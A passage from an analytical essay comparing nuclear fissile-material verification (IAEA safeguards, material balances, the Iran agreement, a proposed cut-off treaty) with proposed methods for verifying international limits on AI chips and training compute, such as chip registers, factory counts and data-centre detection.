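| Reactor | Cooling towers or a water intake; a tall, narrow stack | Its location; vapour or warm water may show that it is running |
| Reprocessing plant | A very tall stack; a long, canyon-like building; waste ponds | Some evidence of a shutdown at large plants, little at small ones |
| Gaseous diffusion plant | Very large roofs; cooling towers; a big substation, often near a power station | Whether it is running, from hot roofs and vapour plumes |
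| Centrifuge plant | Few distinctive features | Very little without other information |

Outsiders have had their clearest success with diffusion plants. A Landsat 5 thermal image of the American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, from March 1994 plainly shows the hot roofs of three process buildings. Zhang concluded that it should be easy to confirm that such a plant had closed. But the method works best on diffusion plants, which most countries have replaced with centrifuges.

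He suggested monitoring reprocessing plants by combining satellite images with krypton-85 samples taken outside the fence. He thought satellites would help little with the small plants in India, Pakistan and Israel, and that only visits could establish whether Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta had stopped. Images are also less useful when a former weapons plant keeps running for civilian purposes, because civilian and weapons work look alike from above. He said that high-resolution images would reveal the main features of hidden plants, which assumes that the owner makes no elaborate effort to conceal them.

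Zhang accepted that a small secret centrifuge plant, making enough HEU for a few bombs a year, might go undetected even with inspections. He thought this mattered less in countries that already had large stockpiles, where a few more bombs would change little. That argument is reasonable for the United States or Russia but weaker for a country with a hundred warheads or fewer.

He also pointed out that governments can restrict what commercial satellite companies sell, or buy every image of a sensitive site. A country without its own satellites could lose access to images during a crisis, when it would need them most.

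### How wide the error ranges remain

Russia has never declared how much fissile material the Soviet Union made, even though it relaxed the secrecy around its nuclear complex in 1995. Analysts estimate how much plutonium was produced from assumptions about each reactor's power output over the years. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) calls these estimates uncertain.

Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union produced 1,250 tonnes of HEU, plus or minus 120. He started from the capacity of each plant over time, which gave about 400 million SWU with an error of 5 per cent, then subtracted the enrichment work used to make fuel for power stations, ships and research reactors. That left 264 million SWU, plus or minus 22 million, for weapon-grade uranium. The error in this figure contributes about 110 tonnes to the uncertainty, and not knowing how much uranium-235 the plants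 left in their waste contributes another 40. These errors are independent, so they combine to √(110² + 40²), or roughly 120 tonnes.

An error of 10 per cent is impressive, but Podvig worked two decades after production ended and had histories of the plants that nobody outside the Soviet Union could have read during the Cold War. The error in tonnes also stays the same as the stock shrinks. Russia had about 760 tonnes left in September 2010 and was due to have 655 after it finished diluting surplus weapons uranium for American power stations. The error of 120 tonnes would then be 18 per cent of the total.

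| Stock of HEU | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World, mid-2008 | International Panel on Fissile Materials | 1,670 tonnes ± 300 |
| Russia, September 2010 | Podvig | 760 tonnes ± 120 |
| Russia, 2019 | James Martin Center | 617–680 tonnes |

The Panel attributed most of the uncertainty in its world figure to Russia. At 25 kg per warhead, 300 tonnes would be enough for 12,000 warheads. The Panel put China's entire stock at 16 tonnes in 2013, which is less than a seventh of the margin of error in Podvig's estimate for Russia.

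The range from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), an American research institute, is much narrower than Podvig's. Since Russia had still not published its total, Podvig's wider range is probably safer to use.

These errors also limit what outsiders can infer from stock estimates about production in any one year. The Soviet Union made HEU for about 39 years, averaging 32 tonnes a year. The 120-tonne error equals almost four years of that output, so outsiders could not have told from the estimated final stock if the Soviet Union had stopped production for three years.

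## What have inspections added to limits on fissile material production?

Inspectors can measure the plutonium passing through a plant to within about 1 per cent, far more accurately than outsiders ever estimated Soviet production. They have had more trouble finding undeclared plants, and their knowledge of a country's stocks goes out of date once the country shuts them out, as Iran has done since June 2025.

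### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the main inspection system, known as safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty does not require this of the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). They have offered some plants for inspection, but the IAEA visits only a few of those.

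The procedure starts with a declaration. A government tells the IAEA which nuclear plants it has, how they are designed and how much material they hold. The IAEA divides each plant into areas, and the operator measures everything that enters or leaves an area. Inspectors check some of these measurements. About once a year the operator cleans out the plant, measures what is left and lets inspectors check the result. This makes it possible to calculate a material balance:

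- material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel, and sends out 7,950 kg as product and 40 kg as waste. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 60 kg, 50 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

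After measuring a container, inspectors can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact, they don't have to measure the container again. Cameras and radiation detectors record movements between visits. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

In enrichment plants, inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust. A little uranium gas escapes whenever workers connect or disconnect a cylinder, and it leaves particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. As Mian and von Hippel explain, a mass spectrometer can measure the enrichment of these particles, so a few of them can reveal that a plant has made HEU. In January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced at Iran's Fordow plant and found two groups of centrifuges connected in a way that Iran had not declared. Dust from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. Iran,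 which had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent, blamed unintended fluctuations.

### What counts as timely detection

The IAEA's detection goals specify a quantity, a time and a probability. The quantity is one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which the agency assumes a bomb could be made: 8 kg of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month if somebody takes it all at once, and within a year if they take it gradually. The agency's criteria are vaguer about probability, calling for a "reasonable probability" of detection.

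These goals are hardest to meet at large reprocessing plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. IPFM gives these measurement errors for each stage:

| Where the plutonium is | Measurement error |
|---|---|
| In used fuel, as calculated by the reactor operator | 3–10%, sometimes more |
| In dissolved fuel, in the input tank | 0.3–1.0% |
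| In purified solution | 0.2–0.8% |
| In waste | 5–25% |

The waste figure matters least, because waste contains less than 0.5 per cent of the plutonium. Even a 25 per cent error in that figure would be at most 10 kg. For the whole plant, the error in the annual balance is about 1 per cent, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities.

If the standard error is 80 kg and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, they should raise the alarm when more than about 130 kg is unaccounted for. The loss of a single significant quantity would then trigger an alarm only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing. A thief would have to take about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

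Inspectors therefore add checks that don't depend on the annual total:

- Cameras and radiation detectors follow the fuel to the input tank, so that the operator can't slip an undeclared batch past the measuring point.
- Instruments track the solution in the tanks continuously. A sudden loss too small to show in the annual balance may be obvious in one tank on one day.
- Samples show the ratio of plutonium to other elements, such as curium. An unexpected ratio suggests that the operator is not running the plant as declared.
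- Inspectors examine a new plant during construction, looking for pipes that don't appear in the design.
- They visit similar plants in the same country at the same time, to stop operators borrowing material to cover a shortfall.

These checks make it harder to divert material unnoticed, but they do not reduce the 80 kg error. In an accident at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, about 160 kg of dissolved plutonium leaked from a broken pipe onto the floor of a sealed cell and went unnoticed for months, until April 2005.

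Small plants are much easier to check. Pakistan's reprocessing plant at Nilore can handle 10 to 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Fuel used to make weapon-grade plutonium contains about 1 kg of plutonium per tonne, so a 1 per cent error there would be at most 0.2 kg a year.

### Plants that nobody declared

Inspectors cannot use a material balance to detect a plant they don't know about. After the discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to adopt. Those that do must declare related activities, such as making centrifuges, and the agency can ask to visit other sites.

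Mian and von Hippel still regard secret production as an unsolved problem. Satellite images show the tunnels and security at Fordow, for example, but the two think people with access to the site probably revealed that it was an enrichment plant.

Inspectors are better at checking a particular building they suspect. A reprocessing plant needs concrete walls one to two metres thick and has very high radiation levels behind them. An inspector could check the thickness with an ultrasonic gauge and the radiation with a simple Geiger counter, without learning anything else about a secret site.

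### The 1997 agreement on plutonium reactors

Checking that a reactor is closed takes far less effort. In September 1997 the United States and Russia agreed never to restart the plutonium production reactors they had shut down, which were all 14 American reactors and 10 of Russia's 13. The other three, at Seversk and Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, also supplied heat and electricity to nearby cities. Russia had agreed in 1994 to close them but never brought the agreement into force, because the cities had no other source of heat.

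The new agreement let the three reactors run on, provided that Russia converted them by 2000 so that they no longer made weapon-grade plutonium. Russia also promised to keep the plutonium they made before then out of weapons. The White House fact sheet in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997) sets out the checks:

| What monitors would check | How |
|---|---|
| Closed reactors in both countries | Seals or other devices, with periodic visits |
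| Converted Russian reactors | Measurements of randomly chosen fresh fuel, and devices that record when fuel comes out |
| New Russian plutonium | Seals on the containers, and measurements of a random selection |

The timing of fuel removal matters because weapon-grade plutonium comes from fuel that spends only a short time in the reactor. Longer exposure produces more of the plutonium isotopes that weapon designers don't want.

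After the first year, monitors could spend at most 16 person-days a year at each site with closed reactors. At first they chose not to use seals and relied on visual checks and photographs. These are still strong evidence that a reactor has stayed closed, since nobody could restart a large reactor between annual visits without leaving traces. IPFM reported in 2008 that the mutual inspections had gone as expected.

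Russia did not convert the working reactors as planned, and in March 2003 the two governments agreed to close them instead. The United States would pay to refurbish one fossil-fuel plant and build another, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Agree to Plutonium Reactor Shutdown*. The two Seversk reactors closed in 2008 and the one at Zheleznogorsk in 2010, a decade after the original deadline for conversion.

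Until then they continued to make weapon-grade plutonium. In the 1997 fact sheet, the amount expected to come under monitoring was 4.5 to 9 tonnes. IPFM's *Countries* page puts the amount separated after September 1997 at about 15 tonnes, and IPFM's *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008) gives 18 tonnes for everything produced since 1994. The agreement failed to end production on time, but it gave American monitors access to the new plutonium to check that it stayed in storage.

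The monitors had no such access to the plutonium Russia had made earlier. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) gives total weapon-grade production up to 2010 as 128 tonnes, plus or minus 8. The 8-tonne uncertainty equals 1,000 significant quantities and is more than half the amount of plutonium the monitors were watching.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

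The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers limited production itself. Its main terms on uranium enrichment were:

| What the agreement covered | Limit or check | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, containing about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
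| Centrifuge manufacture | IAEA monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts | 20 years |

The negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough HEU for one bomb. Iran's oldest centrifuge model does a little under one SWU of enrichment work a year, so 5,060 of them could do about 4,500 SWU a year. At 210 SWU per kilogram, 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium would take 5,250 SWU, or about 14 months. Starting from the permitted stock of enriched uranium would have shortened that time, which is why the agreement limited both the stock and the number of centrifuges.

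The agreement provided for monitoring of centrifuge manufacture to guard against secret plants. Iran stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal, and inspectors kept count of new rotor tubes and bellows. Equipping a hidden plant would have required taking machines from the monitored supply or building a secret factory for the parts. The IAEA was in effect keeping a material balance for machines, which is the part of the agreement that most resembles counting chips.

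The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the uranium and centrifuge limits. The United States nevertheless withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. From July 2019 Iran openly exceeded first the stock limit and then the enrichment limit, and inspectors measured the excess.

Iran stopped applying the agreement's extra monitoring in February 2021. Cameras in the centrifuge workshops kept recording for a time, but Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. The agency concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotor tubes and bellows. Counting the machines at known plants could not restore that knowledge, because Iran could have made others during the gap and put them elsewhere.

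Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, so they kept measuring the uranium. By June 2025 they knew precisely how much there was but had only a poor idea of how many centrifuges Iran had built.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kg, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

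Near-daily inspections stopped with the attacks. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume them, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. Iran dropped the arrangement after the United Nations reimposed sanctions, and a second war began on 28 February 2026.

The IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, says the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. The agency cannot locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The last full inspections were seventeen months ago, but safeguards normally aim to detect a sudden loss of HEU within one month.

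The agency also doesn't know the exact location of Iran's newest declared enrichment plant, which is at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

None of this is evidence that Iran has moved the uranium. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near the Isfahan plant. If inspectors return, they can weigh any uranium they find, but they may struggle to explain a shortfall. Bombing could have buried or scattered some of the material, and if Iran had taken some, it could blame the bombing for the loss.

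Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and attacks have twice followed IAEA findings. Iran also objects to a $20 million American reward for information about its nuclear work. A government that expects its declarations to help an enemy choose targets has a strong reason to stop making them, even if it has nothing to hide.

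### The cut-off treaty

Nuclear-armed countries face no general ban on making more fissile material for weapons, though the proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would impose one. The United States suggested such a ban in the 1950s, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviet Union proposed a halt in 1982, which the United States turned down. The UN General Assembly endorsed negotiations without a dissenting vote in 1993, and in 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on what the talks should cover.

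The talks have never started. The conference's 65 members act by consensus, so any one of them can block its agenda (Arms Control Association, *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*). Pakistan has done so for years. It wants the treaty to cover existing stocks, and points to about 5 tonnes of plutonium that India has separated from power reactor fuel. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states want to ban only future production. Podvig (2024), in *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process*, suggests a compromise in which the treaty would ban only new production but set up a system that countries could also use to eliminate existing material under international control.

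Verification has been the other main dispute. In July 2004 the Bush administration announced that a cut-off could not be effectively verified, and in May 2006 it proposed a draft treaty without international inspections. American diplomats argued that inspections would not give "high confidence in our ability to monitor compliance", even if they were intrusive enough to endanger national security and too expensive for many countries.

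IPFM replied that the technical problems were "significant but manageable". Countries without nuclear weapons already accept such inspections, it pointed out, and almost every nuclear arms treaty has had agreed verification. The panel also worked through the difficult cases:

- **Old reprocessing plants:** inspectors could not retrofit them with all the instruments used at Rokkasho. The panel proposed eight short-notice visits a year and one full stocktaking, which would take about 200 person-days and cost $400,000 a year per plant. The error would be only slightly larger than at Rokkasho, but inspectors might take longer to notice a loss.
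- **Enrichment plants that once made HEU:** old dust could look like evidence of new production. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, so inspectors could estimate a particle's age by counting thorium atoms. In a particle three thousandths of a millimetre wide, made in 1988, there would have been about 376,000 by 2020. The best instruments needed 50,000 to 200,000, so they could have cleared that particle, but one a third as wide would have contained only 14,000.
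- **Secret military sites:** instruments could give a yes-or-no answer. One proposed device would fire a laser at a surface and report only whether it had found uranium and fluorine together, a sign of enrichment.

Mian and von Hippel estimated that verification could double the IAEA's safeguards budget, which was about $250 million in 2013. That would still have been less than 1 per cent of the yearly cost of American nuclear forces.

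The panel's argument about cost is more convincing. The two sides applied different standards of confidence. Like Zhang, the panel was less worried about imperfect detection in countries that already had nuclear weapons. If the United States wanted high confidence of detecting every diversion of a significant quantity, the figures for Rokkasho support its doubts, but ordinary safeguards on Japan's plutonium don't meet that standard through measurement alone either. Naval fuel is a harder problem for the panel because several navies run submarines on HEU and keep the fuel's design secret. Inspectors would have to check that none of the fuel went into weapons without seeing its design.

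President Obama called for a verifiable treaty again in April 2009, but Pakistan renewed its opposition in January 2011, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

In *A Simple Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, Podvig (2025) proposes a narrower ban, on weapon-grade plutonium and weapon-grade HEU only. This would exempt most civilian material and most production for naval reactors, and so avoid many of the hardest inspections. But countries could keep making material just short of weapon grade. If the threshold for uranium were 90 per cent enrichment, Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium would fall below it, even though most of the work of enriching it to weapon grade is already done. The narrower ban would also let India keep separating plutonium from ordinary power reactor fuel, so it might not satisfy Pakistan.

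### Working out what a closed reactor once made

A treaty that covered existing stocks would need a starting figure for each country, and operating records can be lost or forged. Nuclear archaeology is a way of estimating past production from physical traces in the plants themselves. The best-developed method works on reactors built around blocks of graphite, which include most of those that made Soviet plutonium:

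1. The graphite contains tiny amounts of other elements, such as boron. Neutrons destroy boron-10 much faster than boron-11, so the ratio between the two changes as the reactor runs.
2. Inspectors drill small samples from many parts of the reactor and measure the ratios.
3. Each ratio shows how many neutrons passed through that spot over the reactor's lifetime.
4. A computer model of the reactor converts the pattern into the total amount of plutonium it could have made.

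Researchers expect the method to have an error of a few per cent. It doesn't show when a reactor made its plutonium or where the plutonium went, and inspectors have to take the samples before anyone dismantles the core. Reactors without graphite need a different approach, based on permanent metal parts. Past production at enrichment plants is even harder to estimate, because new machines may have replaced those that made the highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could analyse the leftover depleted uranium, if the operator kept it.

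This would be more useful for small programmes than for large ones. A 2 per cent error in Russia's 128 tonnes would be about 2.6 tonnes, enough for more than 600 warheads at 4 kg each. North Korea reportedly declared 37 kg of separated plutonium in its 2007 agreement to end its programme. Even a 5 per cent error in that figure would be less than 2 kg, well under one significant quantity.

Inspectors had already used a related technique in 1992 to show that a North Korean declaration was false. North Korea had declared that it separated plutonium only once, in 1990. Americium builds up in separated plutonium at a known rate, so the amount present indicates when the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations over three years. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium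 the declaration had left out.

South Africa was more cooperative. In 1990, before it joined the NPT, it closed the plant that made its HEU. The IAEA had to check that the declared stock was correct and that nothing was missing from the declaration. By September 1992 the agency could report that South Africa had dismantled and removed the equipment for the highest enrichment levels.

Inspectors in a country that still has nuclear weapons would also have to account for the material inside them. From 1996 to 2002, experts from the IAEA, Russia and the United States developed equipment to confirm that a closed container held more than a set amount of weapon-grade plutonium without revealing the shape of the weapon part. The project ended before either country had submitted any material. UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* proposes that inspectors not check weapons or material in active military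 use at first. A country would declare its total stock, and inspectors would measure the material as it came out of military use, so they could confirm the declared total only after all of it had come out.

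## What would outside data on chips miss, and what would inspections add?

Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and conclude that power use would be a poor way to find a secret cluster of that size. But running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, those chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. A run of that size is the largest allowed under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and takes about a third of the computing DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

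### Small clusters and the errors of outside estimates

Outside estimates have errors far larger than 5,000 chips:

| Outside estimate | Error | Clusters of 5,000 H100s that would fit in the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | About 260 |
| Nvidia's shipments through October 2025, excluding China | About 850,000 H100-equivalents too low | 170 |
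| Power of one 300 MW data centre, from satellite images | Range of about 215 to 420 MW | About 34 |

Twenty clusters with a combined 100,000 H100s would hold about 0.2 per cent of the likely world stock at the end of 2026. Factories made that much computing capacity every day and a half during the year. No estimate of the world total is accurate enough to show if that many chips were missing.

Scher and Thiergart chose twenty clusters of 5,000 chips as their example because a developer might use distributed training to run them as one. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Newer methods do this less often, so they can use slower connections. Google had already trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, though over its own fast network. Even if splitting up a run made it 30 per cent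 more expensive, Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily afford it.

Their figures date from November 2024. The largest data centres of that year held about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so twenty small clusters could have matched one. Epoch AI has since projected that the largest training run of late 2027 could use around 2.5 million, which would take 500 such clusters. Secretly keeping pace with the leading developers has therefore become much harder.

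Catching up with an older model has become easier. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. On that trend, a training run that needed 100,000 H100s in late 2024 would need about 11,000 two years later, or two to three clusters. If AI has sped up research on algorithms since then, the run would need fewer.

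The clusters also need less power than before. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' work per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, which would have cut the 6 MW to 2.3 MW by late 2026. Installed equipment has improved more slowly. Epoch AI's current figures for the Abilene site imply about 4 MW of IT power for 5,000 H100-equivalents, and its projection for Google's Omaha site implies a little over 2 MW by late 2028.

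How much missing some chips matters depends on the limit. Under a cap on the world's computing capacity, 100,000 undeclared H100s would make almost no difference to the total. But a developer could use a single missed cluster to break a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP within a week.

### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, for three reasons. First, a government that already had 5,000 chips could probably house them without outsiders noticing. Second, data centres are a poor target for regulation, since most contain no AI chips, some run classified government networks, and an inspector who got inside one would look for the chips anyway. Third, fewer than 20 plants make the advanced dies, so tracking can start from a short list.

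Epoch AI was more confident about finding buildings when it launched its data centre database. A gigawatt site uses as much electricity as around a million American homes, and Epoch AI argued that its owner would struggle to hide the massive chillers. The 13 sites then in the database averaged about 190,000 H100-equivalents.

The two views are compatible because they concern sites of very different sizes. Scher and Thiergart accept that looking for data centres might work if only those with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. The draft treaty, which Scher helped write a year later, gives a more optimistic assessment. According to its commentary, sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, and intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 and difficult below 100.

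These cut-offs are judgements, and nobody seems to have tested them against an owner who was trying to hide a data centre. The closest thing to such a test is Clymer's image classifier, which found only the data centres above 10 MW. Ten megawatts would run about 8,000 H100s, so the result roughly agrees with the draft's figure of 10,000. But the sample was small, and the owners had no reason to hide their data centres. Nor do the companies in Epoch AI's database, which file permits and announce their plans.

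Tracking chips has a different weakness. Millions are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. If the world stock is 45 million H100-equivalents, a register would have to be 99.8 per cent complete to leave fewer than 100,000 unlisted. Tracking only new chips would be easier, but the draft rejects that because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, and expect chips to be the more reliable target.

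### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors inside a chip factory could count finished packages and identify each model, so they wouldn't have to guess prices or the mix of models. They could also tell whether the plant had switched from AI chips to phone processors, or from an old AI chip to a faster one. Satellite images and wafer totals can't show either kind of switch. AI chips are fairly easy to recognise up close because they carry a lot of high-bandwidth memory and have large circuits for matrix arithmetic.

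Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor the production of memory and logic dies, then follow the chips through packaging, testing, server assembly and installation at a declared site. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but would prevent a country from building up capacity that it could use to race ahead after leaving the treaty.

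Monitoring several stages would let inspectors check one against another, much as nuclear inspectors do with a material balance. Suppose a packaging plant receives enough memory for 1.1 million chips and ships a million. It would have to show inspectors the other 100,000 sets of memory, either in its stores or among its rejects. If 5 per cent of a million chips failed their tests, the plant would have 50,000 rejects, some of which might be repairable. Under the draft, a broken chip therefore counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

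Factory inspections would add most in China, where outsiders can't tell how many Ascend dies SMIC makes. An inspector at SMIC could count them.

Most of the world's AI chips come from TSMC, and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The draft suggests copying an arrangement from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows international inspectors into its nuclear plants under an agreement that also involves the United States.

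They also point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years and weigh or sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left. The inspectors did not need to enter the plants, because a missile is big enough to fill a lorry. A lorry could carry thousands of chips, so inspectors at a chip factory would probably have to work inside.

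### A register of chips and counts at data centres

Factory counts would show how many chips existed, and a register would show where they went. Each country that joined the treaty would have 120 days to list every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. The list would give each group's location, the types and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. Countries would update it every 90 days. Owners would have to keep these chips at declared sites and give two weeks' notice before moving them.

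Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A 16-chip threshold makes sense as a limit on training, but it is about 600 times smaller than the 10,000 chips that intelligence services could probably find. To find clusters between those sizes, governments would have to rely on chipmakers' sales records, their own police and whistleblowers.

Inspectors could check a register by sampling it. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, checking 300 at random would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling can't reveal chips that an owner never listed. To find those, inspectors would have to compare the register with factory and sales records. Such a comparison exposed the missing processors at the cloud company Megaspeed.

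The treaty would also allow inspections of undeclared sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. But as drafted, the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory, although a veto would look suspicious.

Some checks on chips need no visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes methods that the US government or exporters could introduce in about a year. In one, trusted servers send a message to a chip and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometres from the server. This works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it would reveal little about chips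 in a warehouse.

Avellar suggests using the timing check as a first warning and following up with a video tour or a visit if the result looks wrong. Before a sale, exporters could also check who owns the customer and whether its declared use fits its normal business. But a chip owner could stage a video tour, and ownership checks would not catch a customer that broke the rules after the sale. Avellar thinks such methods are worth having if they make smuggling more expensive, even if they don't stop it.

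### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, divide the task of checking large-scale computing into four parts. Inspectors would have to establish that:

- the chips did the work that their operator declared
- that work complied with the rules
- declared data centres did no other large jobs
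- no large clusters were missing from the declarations

The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to cover all four parts so that the system would still work if one layer failed. Three use equipment: security features built into the chips, taps on the connections between them, and external sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

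With external sensors, for example, an operator would declare its jobs and keep enough of the code and data to repeat them. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces on computers that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. They would then use the sensor readings to estimate the chips' total computing and check that the declared jobs accounted for it. If the estimate were uncertain by 5 per cent, a data centre with 100,000 chips could have 5,000 doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues accept that this layer best suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. The draft treaty, with its limit of 10^24 FLOP, could not tolerate one.

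Satellite images and public information supply most of the outside evidence on data centres. Baker and colleagues class them, along with financial audits and inspections for hidden clusters, as supplements rather than layers, because none of these could fully settle any of the four questions. National intelligence is the only layer that outsiders could run entirely without permission, and its findings are difficult for other countries to check.

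Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that would restrict what chips can do. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, but chips that answer questions in text need to send out very little. Operators could wire their chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve users, but they would share data too slowly to train a large model together.

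This would need only minor changes to existing network equipment, and inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. But it might rule out legitimate work with images or video, and it could fail if new training methods needed less communication. If inspectors could not determine what a cluster was doing, the draft treaty would require the operator to shut the cluster down.

### People who could report a violation

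Even a project that shows up in none of this data needs staff, who could report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding those who built and maintained the data centres. If 500 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 92 per cent. With 50 people, it would be 22 per cent. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a threat that stops one employee from reporting will probably stop others.

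Protection and rewards are meant to raise those odds. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against informants, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues add that staff should meet inspectors regularly in person and see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a false declaration.

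The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million. Reporting a government that had ordered a violation would be much harder than reporting a bank.

AI could weaken this method by reducing the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, at least as managers, overseers and maintenance workers.

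### Which methods are ready

The simplest methods are the closest to ready:

| Method | Estimated time to prepare |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Chip register and physical counts at data centres | Less than a year |
| Shared monitoring of data centre entrances | Less than two years |
| Location checks based on signal delay | About a year for exports, according to Avellar; two to four years against a hostile state |
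| Secure monitoring devices fitted beside existing chips | One to three years |
| New chips with secure monitoring built in | Two to five years |

The estimates come from Scher and Thiergart unless the table names another source. Scher and Thiergart differ from Avellar on location checks mainly because they assume a government with its own engineers and physical access to the chips, while she is concerned with export enforcement. Work on the harder methods may have barely started. In November 2025, the draft treaty reported no known significant progress on built-in monitoring over the previous year and still estimated that it would take two to five years.

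The draft leaves inspectors' methods for monitoring a chip factory to an annex that has yet to be written. Even the simpler export checks lack people to carry them out. Avellar reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export rules, is short of money and relies on outdated technology, and that no system exists for accrediting private auditors who could help.

### What inspectors might learn besides compliance

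In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which seismographs could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Daley (2026) argues in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* that each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by technical calculation, and knew that every inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

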